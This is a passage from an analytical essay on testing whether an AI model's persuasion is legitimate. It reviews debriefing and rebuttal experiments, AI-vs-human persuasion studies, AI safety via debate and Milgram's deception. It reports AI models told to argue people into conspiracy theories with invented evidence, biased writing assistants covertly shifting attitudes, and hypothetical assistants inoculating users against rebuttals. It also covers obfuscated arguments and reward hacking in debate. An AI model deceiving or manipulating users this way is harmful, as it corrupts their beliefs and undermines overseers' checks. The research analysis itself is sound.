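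A dispute over science misinformation shows how such figures can mislead. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this average pooled two measures: how far a correction reduced belief, and how much false belief remained compared with people who had never been misinformed. The meta-analysis counted the second as a negative number, so an average near zero meant that the two were about equal, not that corrections did nothing.

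In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling but also reported the effect of corrections alone as 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.50. With an effect of that size, about 61 percent of the time a randomly chosen person who received the correction would believe the false claim less than a randomly chosen person who did not. This estimate may be too high, because the pattern of published results suggests that researchers tend not to publish failed corrections. Butler and colleagues are right that the pooled figure does not answer the question most readers bring to it. For the debrief test, the two quantities are more useful separately, because a correction can clearly reduce a false belief without eliminating it.

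A retracted claim does not always continue to influence people. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers retracted a damaging claim about a person in three experiments. The claim still affected participants' opinions of the person in only one of them, and the effect was small.

Where the effect occurs, it is harder to say whether someone still holds a belief. Someone may agree that there was no flammable material and then mention it again when asked why the smoke was so thick. She has not reviewed the claim and decided to keep it, so it would be odd to say that she endorses it. A tester should ask her directly whether the claim is true, and also ask something she would answer differently if she had dropped it. The homeowner, for example, might agree that the calculation was worthless and still put off the repair.

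### Argued into a conspiracy theory and out again

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiments on debriefing people after an AI has misled them, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers admitted only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI instructed to argue either for it or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. In most conversations the participant sent four or five messages, and the median conversation in the first three experiments lasted between five and six minutes.

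| Model | Change after AI argued for the theory | Change after AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fourth model in Study 4, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first two studies, the AI on average moved people about as far towards a theory, usually a false one, as away from one. Participants in Study 1 rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and found the AI making them more collaborative. Large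 changes were more common among people argued out of a theory, 16 percent of whom moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those argued into one.

The debrief covered both the influence and the facts. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, and told to identify and rebut each false claim.

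In Study 1, the debrief lowered belief by 19.2 points among people the AI had argued into a theory, leaving them 5.8 points below where they had started. They were the only group debriefed in the first three studies. In Study 2, the debrief lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o raised that confidence to 99 percent, and the debrief lowered it to 10 percent.

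These results are good evidence that a debrief can undo uncheckable persuasion, at least immediately afterwards. But the second conversation was itself an argument against the theory, so some of the 19.2 points probably reflect new persuasion as well as recovery from the old. That would explain why people ended up below their starting point. Even then, the typical participant was still undecided. Average confidence in Study 1 rose from about 55 to nearly 70, then fell to just under 50 after the point-by-point rebuttal.

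Both groups in Study 4 received the debrief. It reversed the effect of arguments for the conspiracies and preserved the effect of arguments against them, as a good test should. But Costello and colleagues asked only how strongly people believed the theory. Someone who stopped believing it may have resented the deception or found it entertaining, and their belief rating would be the same either way.

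Study 4 also gives some reason to think the false beliefs were never very secure. Participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard arguments against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, each raised that share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. Posting in favour of a claim is arguably closer to endorsing it than rating it on a slider is. But it also puts a person's reputation at risk, which could make people cautious about posting in favour of a theory they privately accept.

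### When a debrief changed nothing

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*). In their two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about a public issue while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side.

Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some received suggestions of about 24 words in its favour, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote unaided. The roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions also shifted. Another group read the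 AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less.

The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right after they wrote. Neither the warning nor the debrief reduced the shift in attitudes. Most participants who saw the biased suggestions found the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most firmly denied that it had influenced them.

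The size of the initial shifts does not seem to explain the contrast with the conspiracy experiments. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12.5% of the range, and 13.6 points out of 100 is 13.6%. Something else must have made one debrief work and the other fail. No experiment has yet isolated it, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The content of the debriefs is an obvious candidate. Costello and colleagues replaced false claims with facts, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues only revealed a bias. Older experiments fit this pattern surprisingly well:

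| Experiment | What the debrief added to admitting that the evidence was false or biased | Did the change of belief last? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, standard debrief | Nothing | Yes |
| Ross and colleagues, process debrief | How false impressions persevere | Mostly not |
| Anderson, Lepper and Ross | Nothing | Partly |
| Costello and colleagues | A rebuttal of each false claim | No, on average |
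| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Nothing | Yes |

Learning that a score was fake does not tell a student how perceptive she really is, so nothing replaces her old impression. Sometimes, though, admitting the deception does settle the facts. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers tried to convince people that a made-up event had happened to them, and 52 percent believed it. Immediately after the researchers explained that the event was made up, 6.8 percent still did. False memories faded more slowly, from 13.8 to 11 percent of participants, and reached 6 percent three days later. *Debriefing works* likewise found that people no longer believed most of the false memories that outlasted a debriefing about fake news. A tester should therefore not mistake a vivid memory of the assistant's argument for continued belief in it.

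Writing may also matter. People who used the biased assistant produced essays in their own name, and in both the firefighter experiment and the 2017 meta-analysis, beliefs were harder to correct when people had produced their own reasons for them. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, gave Dolan three possible mechanisms: people may adjust their attitudes to fit what they wrote, infer their attitudes from it, or find that the biased arguments come to mind more easily. This explanation fits less well for the people who accepted no suggestions, but the suggestions could still have steered what they chose to write.

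The topics also differed. Someone can show that a claim about chemicals in aircraft trails is false, but a person who has become less supportive of the death penalty may have no false belief to correct, especially if the suggestions were one-sided but accurate. If she learns that the assistant was biased and still finds the argument about wrongful convictions convincing, her new view may be reasonable. On this reading, the debrief did not fail, because people had some reason to keep the attitude it left them with. We cannot tell from the results how many participants were in that position.

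Finally, people may have thought the debrief did not apply to them. Someone who is sure the assistant did not affect her will see nothing to correct when she hears that it was biased. But in a conversation about a conspiracy theory, the AI's attempt to persuade is hard to overlook.

Bare warnings work in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that portraying a chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive in conversation. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning helped people avoid picking up an AI's bias when classifying images. These results count somewhat against the idea that a debrief must always supply facts, and slightly favour an explanation that involves writing or unnoticed influence. But both warnings came early enough for people to discount the AI's contributions as they arrived, and a debrief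 comes too late for that. A direct test would assign people either a conversation or a writing task on the same factual question, then give them an admission of bias with or without a rebuttal.

### Trusting the engineer instead

An engineer's debrief may convince the homeowner that her wall needs repair after all. But she probably cannot check the engineer's claims either, so her change of mind may show only that she trusts him more than the AI.

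Whether the assistant passes this test can depend entirely on how much she already trusts it. Suppose she starts out undecided, the assistant tells her that the wall is safe, and the engineer tells her that it isn't. She believes that the engineer is right 90 percent of the time and that the two make their mistakes independently. If she thinks the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, the odds that the wall is safe are 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent, so she rejects the advice and the assistant fails the test. If she thinks the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and everything else is the same, the odds are 19 to 9, a probability of 68 percent, so she stands by the advice and the assistant passes.

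The conspiracy experiments give the objection some support. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. The AI that debriefed them was also no easier to check than the one that had misled them. If an AI can raise belief in a mostly false theory about as easily as lower it, a false debrief might have worked nearly as well as the true one. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an accurate debrief and others an inaccurate one, then correcting the errors before anyone left. If people abandoned true beliefs as readily as false ones, the debrief test would mostly measure deference.

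ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracies whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. This suggests that much of the effect came from the message rather than from deference. That is only partly reassuring, because a message can be compelling without being true or checkable, as when the assistant's calculation impressed the homeowner.

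One reply is that she can have good grounds for deferring to the engineer. She may be able to check whether he is qualified, whether he sells foundation repairs, and how his earlier verdicts on local houses turned out. Records of such verdicts are scarce, though, and a few satisfied clients would be as weak a reason to trust him as a few satisfied users would be to trust the assistant. Her judgement of his record may also rest on other people's word, but so does nearly everything people know about experts.

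She could also consult several engineers. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of five 94 percent. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. If the three share one answer in half of all cases, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated soil survey, their majority is right only 85 percent of the time. Answers from three copies of one AI model could be even less independent. In Studies 1 and 2, GPT-4o, or a version of it, did both the persuading and the correcting. The corrector was useful because it had different instructions and access to the earlier conversation, but it would have been a poor check on any point where GPT-4o was mistaken.

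The most promising reply is that an expert can break an explanation into parts, some of which a layperson can check. The homeowner may not be able to calculate how far clay shrinks. But once the engineer tells her that the assistant's answer left out the soil, she can confirm this in a minute by searching the answer, even though she could not have noticed the omission unaided. She can also look up whether her street stands on clay, and fix a gauge across the crack.

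Both an AI and an engineer can use true claims to support a false conclusion. In Study 3, only 5.9 percent of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, but its arguments still raised belief by 4.6 points. They used suggestive facts and left out the context. A dishonest engineer could do the same by correctly saying that the house stands on clay, but not mentioning the many sound houses on the same street. The gauge is therefore a better check on him than a soil map, which would show clay whether or not the wall was moving.

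In the debrief, a tester can ask the homeowner what she checked and what she found, as well as whether she still agrees with the assistant. If she says she changed her mind because the engineer seemed to know his job, she has transferred her trust to him, and the test's verdict on the assistant is about as reliable as the engineer's. If she says she searched the assistant's reply and found nothing about the ground, she has her own reason to object to how it persuaded her.

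## Beliefs that survive rebuttal

In the rebuttal test, the homeowner reads the best case against her belief and then says whether she still holds it. Unlike an engineer giving a debrief, who tells her what he thinks is true, the opponent who writes the rebuttal argues that the wall needs repair whether or not it does. She therefore has to weigh his case against the assistant's and decide for herself.

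This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it can cover beliefs that neither events nor experts can settle, such as whether eating meat is wrong. But whenever the belief is true, the tester exposes the person to arguments for something false. As in the outcome test, the person's answer also reveals more about the belief than about the influence.

### What survival is worth

It is natural to give a belief some credit for withstanding strong objections. It deserves that credit only if false beliefs withstand them less often. Let $p$ be the chance that the belief was true before the rebuttal, $s_T$ the share of true beliefs that survive, and $s_F$ the share of false beliefs that survive. Then

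$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{p\,s_T}{p\,s_T + (1-p)\,s_F}.$$

Suppose 70 percent of true beliefs survive rebuttal and 40 percent of false ones do. A belief that began with a 50 percent chance of being true then has a 64 percent chance if it survives, and a 33 percent chance if the person gives it up. If 70 percent of both kinds survive, the chance stays at 50 percent either way. A tester would also learn nothing from rebutting someone who never changes her mind, because all her beliefs would survive, true or false.

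### What moves the two rates

How informative a rebuttal test is depends on how skilled the opponent is compared with the original persuader. Nearly every belief survives a weak opponent. If 95 percent of true beliefs and 90 percent of false ones survive, survival raises the chance that a belief is true only from 50 percent to 51. A very strong opponent defeats most beliefs, including true ones. If only 10 percent of true beliefs and 5 percent of false ones survive, survival is some evidence that a belief is true, but giving up a belief lowers its chance of being true only from 50 percent to 49.

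Order matters too, because the rebuttal always comes last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that a judge may favour the second speaker, so the same group's later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had AI debaters write their arguments simultaneously. A tester could reduce the advantage of coming last by showing the homeowner both cases again, side by side and in random order.

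Some arguments are also too complicated for either side to simplify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. If the assistant's calculation ran to two hundred steps, an opponent might be sure the result was wrong but unable to show the homeowner the mistake. She would see a detailed calculation on one side and a bare denial on the other. Complexity can also defeat true beliefs. If it takes forty pages to explain why a wall is sound, a one-line warning that cracks mean movement may well win. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a form of debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, but the work is theoretical.

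### Human opponents and AI persuaders

A human may not be skilled enough to rebut an AI's persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, a human or an AI used text chat to try to change someone's attitude to one of ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who researched the issues beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Some debaters later received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments.

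The AI shifted attitudes by about 14 points out of 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the other persuaders' effects were.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
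| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The uncoached and coached debaters took part in separate experiments, so the gap between their rows does not cleanly measure the effect of coaching. But coaching clearly did not remove the AI's lead. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on the policy questions, and it raised almost 15 pence more per person when participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

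If an AI moved someone 14 points towards a belief and an elite human debater then moved her 8 points back in conversation, she would keep 6 points of the change whether or not the AI had been right. This is only a rough estimate, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not have people hear one side and then the other. Still, it suggests that many false beliefs would survive a human's rebuttal, and a tester would count them as misses.

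A written rebuttal may do better than one typed during a live chat. The debaters had to compose every message during the chat, could not paste in prepared text, and could not type while they waited for a reply. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An engineer with a day to write could include as many points as the assistant did, although he could not answer the homeowner's questions within a second. Humans have also done about as well as an older model when each side answered the other. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 percent of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters.

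Making the two cases equally long would make the contest fairer, but it would not make the truth more likely to win. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong (a correlation of 0.05). An opponent therefore cannot rely on readers to notice falsehoods and has to point them out.

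Most of the persuasive effect also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A rebuttal's effect may fade just as much, in which case a belief that someone gave up on the day of the rebuttal could return.

### Letting two AIs argue

One remedy is to have another AI write the rebuttal. This resembles *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things, so one AI wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to determine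 whether this holds in a given setting.

A judge could rule on a claim she could never work out herself. Suppose one debater says that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those figures must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and asks the same question about it. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. With perfect debaters, this approach could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But it works only when the argument divides neatly and the honest debater can find the faulty half, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

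According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved human judges' accuracy on questions about long texts in early experiments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a large benefit for human judges answering questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. The judges were right 60 percent of the time unaided, 78 percent after questioning a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, and 88 percent after a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advocates made them less accurate.

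The debaters could quote from the story, however, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, the dishonest debater could have made up a different story. The homeowner has no similar tool for checking claims about masonry.

Two later studies are closer to her situation, because they recorded what people believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 sessions and a single, randomly assigned side in another 448. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when they heard both sides, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent when they heard only one.

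Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read three short rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

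The gain from debate is probably smaller than in that first result. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The table therefore combines all three groups (324 people). The survival rates are calculated from the published counts, and the last two columns are based on an assumed initial 50 percent chance that the belief was true.

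| What people heard | True beliefs that survived | False beliefs that survived | Chance of truth if the belief survives | Chance of truth if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one AI arguing against the belief | 49% (69 of 140) | 25% (21 of 83) | 66% | 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% (240 of 283) | 55% (91 of 165) | 61% | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 84% (132 of 157) | 65% (109 of 167) | 56% | 31% |

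True beliefs survived more often than false ones in every row, so the rebuttal test can work. But survival is modest evidence that a belief is true, and after a debate it is weaker evidence than in the invented example of 70 and 40 percent. A change of mind after a debate is more informative, because most people who have heard both sides keep their beliefs, and those who change their minds were usually wrong before. People give way to a lone opponent so often that a change of mind is then much weaker evidence that they were wrong.

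A tester can learn a little more by asking how sure people are. In a pooled analysis by Carro and colleagues, 61 percent of judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 74 percent among people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher.

These rates may not apply to beliefs an AI has planted. The participants arrived with their own opinions or guesses, whereas the homeowner has already heard a detailed case for hers. Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations followed persuasion by an AI, but the corrector's task was to set out the facts, not simply to argue against the belief.

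The rates may also change as debaters improve. In tests across four games described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debate ends in the right verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims the judge sees.

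No comparable rates exist for moral and political beliefs. Carro and colleagues chose factual questions because accuracy is hard to measure without an agreed answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as a case where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. The rebuttal test is most attractive for such questions, but a tester cannot find out how well it works on them.

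### True beliefs that fall to a clever rebuttal

When GPT-4o argued alone against a true belief, people gave up that belief 51 percent of the time. Those with mainstream views about COVID-19 did so 61 percent of the time, and sceptics 39 percent. If an assistant had honestly persuaded them of those true beliefs, a tester who took the change of mind as evidence of improper persuasion would have raised a false alarm in about half the cases.

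One debate in Carro and colleagues' study shows how this can happen. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The opposing debater argued that the government had only paid for research and found such flights impractical, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That sounds like a convincing refutation to someone who has never heard of Concorde, but it fails once the other debater mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

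Letting the original side reply therefore protects true beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people gave up only 15 percent of them. But a reply also protects false beliefs, which people gave up 75 percent of the time when a lone AI argued against them and 45 percent of the time after a debate. A tester who allows a reply will wrongly flag fewer true beliefs but miss more false ones. Which error is worse depends on the belief. If the homeowner gives up a true belief that her wall is sound, she pays for an inspection, but if she keeps a false one, the wall may fall.

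The danger would grow if a developer trained the opponent to change people's minds, because the opponent would earn the same reward for talking someone out of a true belief as out of a false one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some evidence from mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. A model that faced a critic during training exploited the judge's mistakes less than a model trained without one. The paper warns, however, that the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead unless the developer constrains the model and the critic.

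### False beliefs with the objections already answered

A persuader can also prepare someone to dismiss a rebuttal before hearing it. Suppose the assistant had told the homeowner that an engineer would probably bring up the clay, that a century-old house finished settling long ago, and that firms frighten people about clay to sell surveys. When the engineer does bring it up, she already has a reply, and his warning may even make the assistant look well informed.

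William McGuire developed the psychological theory of *inoculation* in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A person first learns that someone may attack her belief, then sees a weakened form of the attack together with an answer to it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation works in many settings and that the resistance extends to arguments the person was never warned about.

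Researchers mostly study inoculation as a defence against misinformation. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes inoculation against particular claims from inoculation against manipulative techniques. An assistant could misuse both kinds. Its remark about old houses would protect the homeowner's belief from one objection, while its remark about frightening people could lead her to dismiss anything an engineer says. Either remark would have less effect if she distrusted the assistant, because people may reject an inoculation when they distrust its source.

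AI can already do some of this work. In *Proactive Defense* (2025), one AI agent looks for weaknesses in a text and another rewrites it to withstand attack. The second agent is instructed to correct the fallacies but keep all the original information, so a false claim that involved no fallacy would presumably stay in.

Even moderate protection could make the rebuttal test nearly useless. If it raised the survival rate of false beliefs from 40 to 65 percent and left the rate for true beliefs at 70, a belief with a 50 percent chance of being true would have only a 52 percent chance after surviving. Choosing an objection that the assistant did not mention may not help much, because the resistance extends to those objections too. It would be better to let the opponent read the original conversation and reply to the assistant's answers to objections as well as its main argument.

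Good advisers answer objections too, so the tester should not treat every answered objection as a trick. A doctor who recommends a vaccine may explain why a rumour about it is wrong before the patient hears it. The tester should judge her explanation by whether it is accurate and deals with the rumour itself, instead of giving the patient a reason to ignore whoever repeats it.

Inoculation also makes a poor rebuttal risky. A weak argument against a belief, one that the person can easily answer, resembles the weakened attack that McGuire recommended for building resistance. If her opponent only insists that all cracks are dangerous, the homeowner may reject his argument and then be harder to convince when someone mentions the clay.

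## Selective debriefing: who is told, and what they are told

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its assistant advises people about cracked walls, so it hires engineers to explain the facts to users and ask whether they still endorse the advice. The developer chooses which users to debrief and which facts the engineers give them, and some users will never answer. Each of these can distort the result, even if the engineers and users are honest. If the engineers debriefed only people whose walls later moved, they would hear mostly complaints. Users would mostly be grateful if they were told how much they saved on inspections but not about the clay. And if the developer asks its questions inside the assistant's app, it will miss everyone who felt misled and deleted the app.

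### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Suppose an assistant advises 100 people on whether to buy a heat pump. Fifty buy one, and 10 of them regret it. The assistant talks the other 50 out of buying, and 25 of them should have bought one but never find out. A developer that surveys only the buyers will find that 20 percent regret their purchase, but the assistant advised 35 percent of the whole group badly.

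A developer that trained its assistant to reduce the regret it can see might make the advice worse. Suppose the next version talks 25 more people out of buying, the 10 who would have regretted it and 15 who would have been happy. None of the remaining 25 buyers has regrets, so visible regret drops from 20 percent to zero, but the assistant has now advised 40 people badly instead of 35. The non-buyers in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues could also have been badly advised without anyone noticing.

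The remedy is to debrief the non-buyers too. An energy adviser could pick 20 people at random from each original group and use their bills to work out whether a heat pump would have suited them. On average, the adviser would find that 4 of the 20 buyers and 10 of the 20 non-buyers had received bad advice, which is 35 percent overall. Some of the non-buyers will be sorry to hear it, but they can still buy a heat pump. This works because an expert can estimate fairly well what a heat pump would have saved, whereas nobody could estimate how a marriage would have turned out for someone whom an assistant had talked out of it.

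### When the AI told the truth

In three of their four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues debriefed only people whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory. A tester also needs to debrief people whom the AI persuaded of something true, and some of those debriefs have to be misleading. If every debrief is accurate, someone who simply believes whoever spoke to her last will seem to judge the AI's influence perfectly.

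| What the AI persuaded her of | Accurate debrief | Misleading debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Something false | Argues against the belief | Supports the belief |
| Something true | Supports the belief | Argues against the belief |

The most useful comparison is between the two cells in which people are told their belief is false. Suppose belief falls by 18 points out of 100 when an accurate debrief corrects a false belief, and by 15 points when a misleading debrief disputes a true one. A confident correction then lowers belief by 15 points whether or not it is right. Only the other 3 points are evidence about the original persuasion, but a tester who ran only the accurate debrief would have counted all 18.

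Even the 3-point difference is hard to interpret, because it could arise from the accurate debrief being better written or the false beliefs being less plausible to begin with. Detecting it also takes a large sample. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a tester needs about 30 people per group for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an 18-point fall from no change, but about 1,090 per group to distinguish it from a 15-point fall.

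### Whether a tester may mislead people

Researchers who deceive participants usually justify it partly by telling them the truth afterwards. A misleading debrief withholds that truth when the person has most reason to think the deception is over. The researchers then have to correct it in another debrief, which she has less reason to believe. The correction may also fail because beliefs often outlast the evidence for them. If a tester has talked her out of a true belief, lingering doubt does little harm when the belief is about the first supersonic airliners, but it could make her ill when the belief is about a vaccine.

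Misleading debriefs are probably acceptable only on trivial subjects, with volunteers who have agreed to some deception and who are told the truth before they leave. A developer should not use them on its customers, who may have a real stake in the answer, as the homeowner did when she asked about the wall she has to live next to.

The philosophers David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed *authorized deception*, in which researchers tell people beforehand that the study will deceive them, but not about what, and let them decide whether to take part. *Deception & The Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2013), a Carnegie Mellon University course handout, asks students whether Stanley Milgram's obedience study would have worked as well with this warning. If researchers gave the warning in a study of debriefs, people expecting a lie would probably distrust accurate and misleading debriefs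 alike, so both would influence them less than in ordinary life.

A tester can learn some of the same things without lying, for example by giving the accurate debrief to people who never spoke to the persuader. If their belief falls nearly as far, most of the effect is new persuasion by the debrief, and very little is recovery from the earlier persuasion. The tester can also use honest disagreement between experts. If two engineers disagree about a set of walls, the tester could choose at random which of them debriefs each homeowner, record her answer, and then give her the other opinion too. Once gauges show which walls were moving, the tester has both accurate and mistaken debriefs, all of them sincere. However, experts disagree mostly about difficult cases, so the results may not apply to easy ones.

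### What Milgram's volunteers were glad about

Milgram's study is also the best-known case of people later approving of having been deceived. Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited about 780 people for what he described as research on punishment and learning. Each volunteer gave what seemed to be electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts, to a "learner" in the next room, who was an actor. In the standard version, 65 percent of volunteers continued to 450 volts, and some became extremely distressed.

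When critics accused Milgram of harming his volunteers, he pointed to a follow-up questionnaire in which 83.7 percent said they were glad or very glad to have taken part and 1.3 percent said they were sorry. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, 44 percent were "very glad", and 64 percent said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over.

The people who did not answer cannot account for much of this. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that 659 of 800 participants gave feedback. Even if the other 141 had all been sorry, about 69 percent of the 800 would still have been glad, though the share who were sorry would have risen from 1.3 to about 19 percent. Milgram's other reassurance was weaker. A psychiatrist met former volunteers and found no lasting harm, but Brannigan (2013) reports in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that only 120 people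 were invited. The 32 who came would not have included anyone who wanted nothing more to do with Yale.

A bigger problem is what the volunteers knew when they answered. In his first article, in 1963, Milgram described a "dehoax" and a friendly reconciliation with the learner after each session. But the journalist Gina Perry later spent four years working through Milgram's papers at Yale and interviewing former volunteers. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) summarises her finding that roughly 600 people, about three-quarters of the total, left the laboratory believing that they had shocked a man. Most of them learned the full story only in July 1962, when Milgram sent them a report and the questionnaire. By then the earliest volunteers had waited about eleven months.

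*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) reports that in the meantime the experimenter apparently told most participants that the warning labels on the machine applied to mice and small rats, so the learner had suffered less than his screams suggested. Milgram feared that if people knew the shocks were fake, word would spread through New Haven and spoil the later sessions. Not everyone believed the story about the labels, and one man checked the newspaper obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner.

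Milgram was willing to mislead people out of kindness too. In one version of the experiment, each volunteer brought someone he knew to play the learner, and Milgram secretly taught the learner to fake his cries. Milgram suggested that one volunteer who had obeyed tell his friend he had known all along that the shocks were not real. This might have saved the friendship, but if the friend had later said he was glad to have taken part, he would have been approving of a false version of events.

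The July report told people that the shocks were fake and explained why the deception had been necessary. Milgram wrote that the experiments "represent the first efforts to understand [obedience] in an objective, scientific manner". *'Happy to have been of service'*, an analysis of the replies by Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, argues that the volunteers' happiness is what most needs explaining, and traces much of it to Milgram's success in convincing people that they had contributed to science. Stephen Reicher told The American Scholar that volunteers who could not see the scientific benefit had been confused or even troubled, and became content once Milgram persuaded them that the cause was noble. Jarrett (2017) similarly argues that the debrief influenced the answers to the questionnaire, which came well after it, whereas interviews recorded straight after the sessions avoid this problem.

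Milgram's report to participants left out his opinion of those who had obeyed. Brannigan notes that Milgram assured them in person that their behaviour was normal and understandable, but said in print that they had acted "in a shockingly immoral way". Fewer would probably have been glad to have taken part if the report had included that sentence.

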